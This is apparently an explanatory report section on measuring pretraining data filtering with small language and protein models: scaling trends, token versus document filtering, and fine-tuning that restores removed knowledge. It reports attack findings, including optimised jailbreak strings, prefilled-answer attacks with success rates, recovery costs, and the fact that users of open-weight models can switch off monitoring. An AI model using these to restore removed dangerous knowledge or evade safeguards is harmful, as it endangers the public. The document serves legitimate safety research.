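| Use a specialised field, such as proteins | The large models that ordinary text requires before there is any ability to measure | Filtering works similarly in that field and in ordinary text |

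### A series of small models

Researchers can train models of several smaller sizes, with and without filtering the training text, and see whether the filter's effect grows or shrinks as the models get larger. Because each model is smaller and trains on less text, the whole set can cost less than one large model.

Neil Rathi, of Anthropic and Stanford University, and Alec Radford, an independent researcher, used this design in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They trained models of six sizes, from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Models this small know too little about real weapons for a filter to make a measurable difference, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, which is closely related.

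They trained each model on the amount of text that makes the best use of the computation, usually about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio and at EleutherAI's training speed, the largest model would take about 270 H100-hours. Training all six sizes in four versions would take about 1,600 H100-hours, a tenth of what EleutherAI needed for a single *Deep Ignorance* model.

Most filters discard whole documents, but Rathi and Radford also tried removing individual tokens. In one version, the model reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. The other version also replaces those tokens with a placeholder, so the model never sees them. Medical text was spread thinly across the corpus. Only about 23 percent of documents had no medical tokens, and about half of the tokens in the documents that the document filter removed were not medical.

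For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced biology ability less than document filtering did. The researchers tested this on 521-million-parameter models, varying the share of tokens they removed between 3 and 50 percent. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered models scored close to chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on subjects outside biology and medicine.

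The researchers also fine-tuned the filtered models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered ones. At the largest size, this took 13 times as much text after token removal as after an existing method that removes knowledge from a trained model. After document filtering, it took 1.5 times as much as after that method.

### Fitting the trend and extending it

The study's main result is a trend across sizes. Its measure is loss, the average error a model makes in predicting each token, so a lower loss is better. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the unfiltered models' loss L on medical text falls along a roughly straight line as training computation C increases:

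L = A × C^(−α)

where A and α are constants that researchers estimate from the models they have trained. Rathi and Radford took the loss of each filtered model and used the line to find how much computation an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss. The filter's effect is then

slowdown = (computation used by the filtered model) / (computation an unfiltered model would need)

The slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

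A 7,000-fold slowdown can correspond to a much smaller increase in loss. If α were 0.05, for instance, cutting an unfiltered model's computation by a factor of 7,000 would raise its loss by only 56 percent. The estimate of 7,000 is also less certain than it looks, because it seems to depend on extending the line below the data. The largest model took roughly 900 times as much computation as the smallest, so an unfiltered model with 7,000 times less computation than the largest would be smaller than any in the series.

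Extending it upwards to frontier models is a much bigger step. Suppose that the filtered models also follow a straight line, L = B × C^(−β), with a smaller exponent β because they improve more slowly. Setting the two losses equal gives

slowdown = (B/A)^(1/α) × C^(1 − β/α)

The slowdown then keeps growing as long as β is smaller than α, but its predicted size is very sensitive to the ratio between them. Document filtering has a slowdown of 30 at about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. At the 5 × 10²⁶ operations that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the predicted slowdown is about 120 if β is 90 percent of α and about 500 if β is 80 percent of α. Both predictions assume that the lines stay straight while computation increases more than a millionfold. The lines can't stay straight forever, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero.

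In this study, filtered models' loss on medical text still fell as they grew, though more slowly than unfiltered models' loss, so a growing slowdown doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less. Even if the slowdown were 7,000 at Grok 4's scale, the filtered model would predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 7 × 10²² operations, more than twice as many as a *Deep Ignorance* model used. Judging the risk of misuse requires knowing this absolute level of ability as well as the gap between filtered and unfiltered models.

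Testing at only one small size can hide an intervention's effect or exaggerate it. Rathi and Radford found that their models below 1.8 billion parameters were too weak for the medical exams, so even a very effective filter would have appeared to do nothing. For *Beyond Safe Data*, the Tsinghua team trained models of four sizes, from 135 million to 4 billion parameters, with safety judgements inserted either throughout training or only in post-training. Models trained on the judgements from the start were better at recognising unsafe text at every size, but those given them only in post-training improved rapidly with size. A test at the smallest size alone would therefore have exaggerated the advantage of starting in pretraining.

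### Branching and start times

Researchers can also save compute by starting from a partly trained model instead of training a smaller one. They run the last phase of training twice from a released checkpoint, once with the intervention and once without. EleutherAI's annealing runs, for example, took about 1,400 GPU-hours each, less than a tenth of a complete run. With Ai2's Olmicro checkpoints, researchers could repeat this comparison at each of the five model sizes and fit a trend to the results.

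Branching is a fair test of a change that a developer would make late in training, such as adding synthetic documents during annealing. It is a poor substitute for filtering from the start, because the checkpoint has already learned from the text researchers want to remove. Rathi and Radford began token filtering at different points in training, with models of up to 521 million parameters. Filtering that began 40 percent of the way through was about ten times less effective than filtering throughout, as measured by the slowdown. A filter that fails in a late branch may therefore still work if a developer applies it from the start.

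Starting early is not always best for interventions meant to change behaviour. Sam and colleagues gave models rewritten and labelled data from different points in training, then fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which can weaken safety training even though the problems are harmless. With ordinary text generation, the safest model was the one that had received the data from 20 percent of the way through training, but with the search procedure that relies on the warning marker, it was the one that had received the data from the beginning.

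The team also attacked each model with text strings optimised to make it comply with harmful requests. With the search procedure, the best start time was different again, and models that started at 20 or 60 percent resisted much better than the one that started at 0. With ordinary generation, the start time made no noticeable difference. A developer would therefore need to know how people will use a model, and which attacks to expect, before choosing a start time.

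Start time also affected general knowledge. On TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, the model whose intervention started at 0 percent of training scored 12.7 percent, compared with 5.8 percent for the one that started at 60 percent. Sam and colleagues attribute such gains to the quality of the synthetic text. The amount of that text may therefore matter as well as its timing, since the intervention covered 600 billion tokens of training for the first model but only the last 240 billion for the other. To separate the two effects, researchers could give every model the same number of rewritten documents, packed more densely for models that start later.

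This design saves less training than branching from someone else's checkpoint. The models that start at 20 and 60 percent can share their early training with the model that sees only safe text, which would reduce the total for the four runs from 2,400 to 1,920 billion tokens. The saving grows if researchers compare more late start times.

### Protein models

Protein language models train on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of words. They learn to predict some amino acids that are hidden in each sequence. Even models with a few million parameters can do this to some extent, so researchers can study filtering across a wide range of model sizes. Public databases also record which organism each protein comes from, which lets researchers remove all viral proteins without building a text classifier.

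Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), including researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, trained 23 protein language models for *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. The models came in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and each was trained on about 315 billion tokens. Training all 23 would take a little over 20,000 H100-hours at the efficiency the team assumed in its cost estimates, roughly a third more than training one *Deep Ignorance* model.

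The four filters ranged from narrow to broad:

- The narrowest removed proteins from families of viruses that infect humans, 0.11 percent of the sequences.
- The next removed those from families that infect any eukaryote, a group that includes animals, plants and fungi. This came to 0.26 percent.
- The third removed all viral proteins, 0.88 percent.
- The broadest also removed non-viral proteins that closely resemble viral ones, for a total of 4.8 percent.

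At 3 billion parameters, the team could afford only the two broadest filters and an unfiltered baseline.

The filter's effect grew with model size, as it had for medical text. In one test, models predicted how mutations change a protein's function or stability, and were scored on how well their ranking of mutations matched laboratory results, with 1 being a perfect match. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 for unfiltered models but by only 0.071 for models trained without viral proteins. On other proteins, the two improved almost equally. The filter had no statistically significant effect on this test below 650 million parameters, so a team that stopped at 150 million would have missed it.

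Broader filters worsened viral predictions more, but with diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, the broadest filter removed 42 times as many sequences as the narrowest but had only 1.6 times the effect on the loss. Much of the effect came from one family of viruses, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had learned best, so an average over all viruses is a poor guide to a filter's effect on any particular family.

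Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing viral proteins and measured how much computation they needed to match the unfiltered models. They tested the models only at intervals, so each result is a range. The table gives the results for the broadest filter, on predicting hidden amino acids in proteins from bacteria-infecting and unclassified viruses. The number of steps is derived from the team's method of counting operations, and the cost is based on its assumed price of $4 per H100-hour.

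| Parameters | Operations to recover | Fine-tuning steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | less than 0.04 × 10¹⁸ | 500 or fewer | less than $1 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 × 10¹⁸ | 1,000–1,500 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3,500–4,000 | $14–15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 × 10¹⁸ | 3,000–5,000 | $47–79 |

The team suggests that recovery could become a substantial obstacle for much larger models. The table supports this only weakly. The largest model clearly needed more computation than the 650-million-parameter one, but each step takes about four times as much computation at that size, and the two models' ranges for the number of steps overlap. If the number of steps has stopped growing, restoring a model 100 times larger would cost less than $8,000.

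The study's results appear to conflict with those of Rathi and Radford, who found that larger models needed a smaller share of their pretraining computation to recover. But their larger models had also trained on much more text, so the share could fall even while the absolute amount rose. Maiwald and colleagues used the same amount of pretraining text at every size. Anyone fitting a trend for tamper-resistance has to decide whether the share or the absolute amount matters, and an attacker's cost depends on the absolute amount.

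Filtering is already a common safeguard for biological models, so the results matter directly for them. Their relevance to chatbots is less certain, because viral protein sequences are mostly public, which makes the attack easy to prepare, whereas good text on real weapons may be hard to assemble. The team also trained each combination of model size and filter only once. Other groups can't retest the models because the team withheld the weights, filtered data and fine-tuning code to guard against misuse.

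### Rebuilding what the filter removed

Critics of small-scale filtering studies argue that a capable model could work out the missing knowledge from what remains. A model that had never read about bombs, for example, might still know enough physics and chemistry to design a compact device that releases a lot of energy at once. News reports and fiction would supply further hints. A developer could not remove the abilities needed for this without ruining the model, because the same abilities make it useful for science. If this is right, filtering could look better at every size researchers can afford to test and then fail in models that reason well.

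There is evidence that models can rebuild some of what a filter removes. In the artificial world of drugs from *Beyond Safe Data*, the filtered model recovered missing facts by reversing ordinary warnings about side effects. Rewriting the harmful sentences as descriptions of dangerous behaviour worked even less well than removing them. With rewriting, attacks succeeded 43 percent of the time when the attacker supplied the start of the answer and 62 percent of the time after harmless fine-tuning. But the model had only 135 million parameters, and recovering the missing facts did not require much reasoning because they were simple reversals of sentences it had read.

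The protein study offers a more realistic test. Maiwald and colleagues took the largest model they had trained with the broadest filter and fine-tuned it on laboratory results for mutations in non-viral proteins only. This permitted data raised its score on viral mutations from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But the unfiltered model also improved with the same fine-tuning and kept a lead of 0.091. When the team removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mostly on those families, which suggests that the models couldn't easily infer one family from another.

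Neither experiment involved a model that can reason at length in words, and no study discussed here compares such a model with a version whose data was filtered from the start of pretraining. Moonshot's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro comes closest. The version with safeguards still passed four-fifths of the company's hacking test. It may have worked out the missing knowledge for itself, but Moonshot removed material only from midtraining onwards, so the model may have learned it before then.

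### Search tools

A model that can search the web can look up information missing from its training data instead of reconstructing it. The *Deep Ignorance* models did almost as well as their baseline when the prompt contained the missing information. Larger models would probably be better at using it, because they can combine information from several long documents.

It is still unclear how much protection filtering leaves in practice. A model trained without material on a subject might search for the wrong things or miss mistakes in what it finds. To measure this, researchers would have to give a filtered model and its unfiltered baseline the same search tool and the same long task, which none of the studies discussed here did. OpenAI let gpt-oss search the web in its biology tests but had no unfiltered version for comparison.

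Rathi and Radford accept that search tools could undermine filtering in larger models, but think filtering would still help. A model that lacks the knowledge has to look it up and reason about it at length, which gives a monitoring system more text in which to detect misuse. Rathi and Radford did not test this argument, and it applies mainly to models that a company runs on its own servers, since anyone who downloads an open-weight model can switch the monitoring off.

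### Documents that the filter misses

Larger models generally learn more from each example, so the few documents that slip past a filter may be enough to teach them what it was meant to remove. In the protein study, larger filtered models improved faster with each step of fine-tuning, which partly supports this concern. In pretraining, though, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size in both that study and the medical one. Maiwald and colleagues also cite work by Roland and colleagues that found the same pattern in language models of up to 5 billion parameters. Up to that size, better learning from missed documents has not cancelled the effect of filtering.

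Rathi and Radford tested how much a filter's mistakes matter by randomly changing some of their classifier's labels and retraining models of up to 521 million parameters. The first few added errors did the most harm. Even before the changes, the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 percent of tokens. The researchers could compensate for errors by removing more text, but this somewhat weakened the models' other abilities.

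The size of the corpus may be a bigger problem than the size of the model. EleutherAI's blocklist caught 98 percent of the sensitive documents in a trial. Reflection AI's Beam trained on 43 times as much text as a *Deep Ignorance* model. If the same share of its corpus were sensitive, a filter that missed 2 percent would leave

0.02 × 43 = 0.86

or nearly nine-tenths as much sensitive text as the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* baseline saw. Much of it might be repetition, and it would make up a tiny share of the corpus, so the model would not necessarily learn as much from it. Still, a trend fitted to small models on small corpora can't rule this out. Researchers could test it fairly cheaply by training one small filtered model on far more text than usual and checking whether the missing knowledge gradually returns.

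### What cheap public work can settle

Small experiments are good for comparing methods. They can show whether removing tokens works better than removing documents, how much less effective filtering is when it starts late, and how accurate a classifier needs to be. Researchers can also repeat small runs with different seeds, which none of the larger studies could do. The results hold for the sizes tested, and if a method fails badly at those sizes, a developer has little reason to spend millions on it, unless the models were too weak for the test.

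Experiments on small models can also disprove general claims. If an attack that takes little compute restores the removed knowledge in a 1-billion-parameter model, then filtering does not always prevent such attacks from working. A failed attack is weaker evidence, because a better attack, or the same attack on a more capable model, might succeed.

Public experiments could extend the trend to larger models, and Rathi and Radford call for tests beyond 7 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 4,100 H100-hours, and a 20-billion-parameter model about 33,000. A matched pair of 20-billion-parameter models would cost around $200,000 at the late-November price, less than half the value of EleutherAI's contract. If the effect of filtering begins to shrink at some size, such runs might reveal this before anyone relies on filtering in a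 frontier model. They would still be far below frontier scale, even if the effect kept growing.

Some questions require a company's cooperation but not a frontier-scale training run. Outsiders don't know how much sensitive text a company's corpus contains or how much of it the filter misses. The company could train a series of small models on its corpus, with and without the filter, and publish the trend without releasing any documents. An outside evaluator with enough access could also test whether a finished, filtered model can help with a dangerous task, including when it has search tools, without needing an unfiltered model for comparison.

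Measuring how much a filter changed a frontier model requires a second version of that model. Rathi and Radford describe a situation in which a company might have one anyway. It could offer a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users, making the second by training the first on the removed material. The second model would not be a true baseline, because it would learn that material late and receive extra training. But comparing the two would take little more work than running the tests.
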